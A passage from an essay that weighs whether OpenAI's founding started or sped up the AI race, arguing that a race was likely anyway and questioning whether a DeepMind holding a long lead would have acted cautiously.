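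The best case against the claim that the founding started a race begins with the same transformer paper, because any well-funded group could use the design once Google had published it. Several of the researchers who wrote it soon left to start companies. Brockman had been planning an AI company anyway, and Musk was looking for a counterweight to Google before Altman wrote to him. Even without OpenAI, someone would probably have scaled up language models by the early 2020s. If Google had done it in secret, the public and governments might have met a much more powerful system with no warning, and one company would have controlled it.

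Both cases can be partly right, because they concern different effects. Many rich companies wanted the same technology, so a race of some kind would very likely have happened without OpenAI. But OpenAI changed who was in it and probably brought the intense phase forward. Others matched ChatGPT quickly, which suggests that this phase came perhaps a year or two early rather than Metaculus's twelve, though nobody has measured this. It is harder to judge whether the labs became less careful as a result, since that depends on how Google would have behaved with no one close behind it. Google owned DeepMind and had already let the lab's safety board lapse after one meeting, when Google had the lead and OpenAI hadn't yet opened. That is a reason to doubt critics' assumption that DeepMind would have used a long lead to be cautious.
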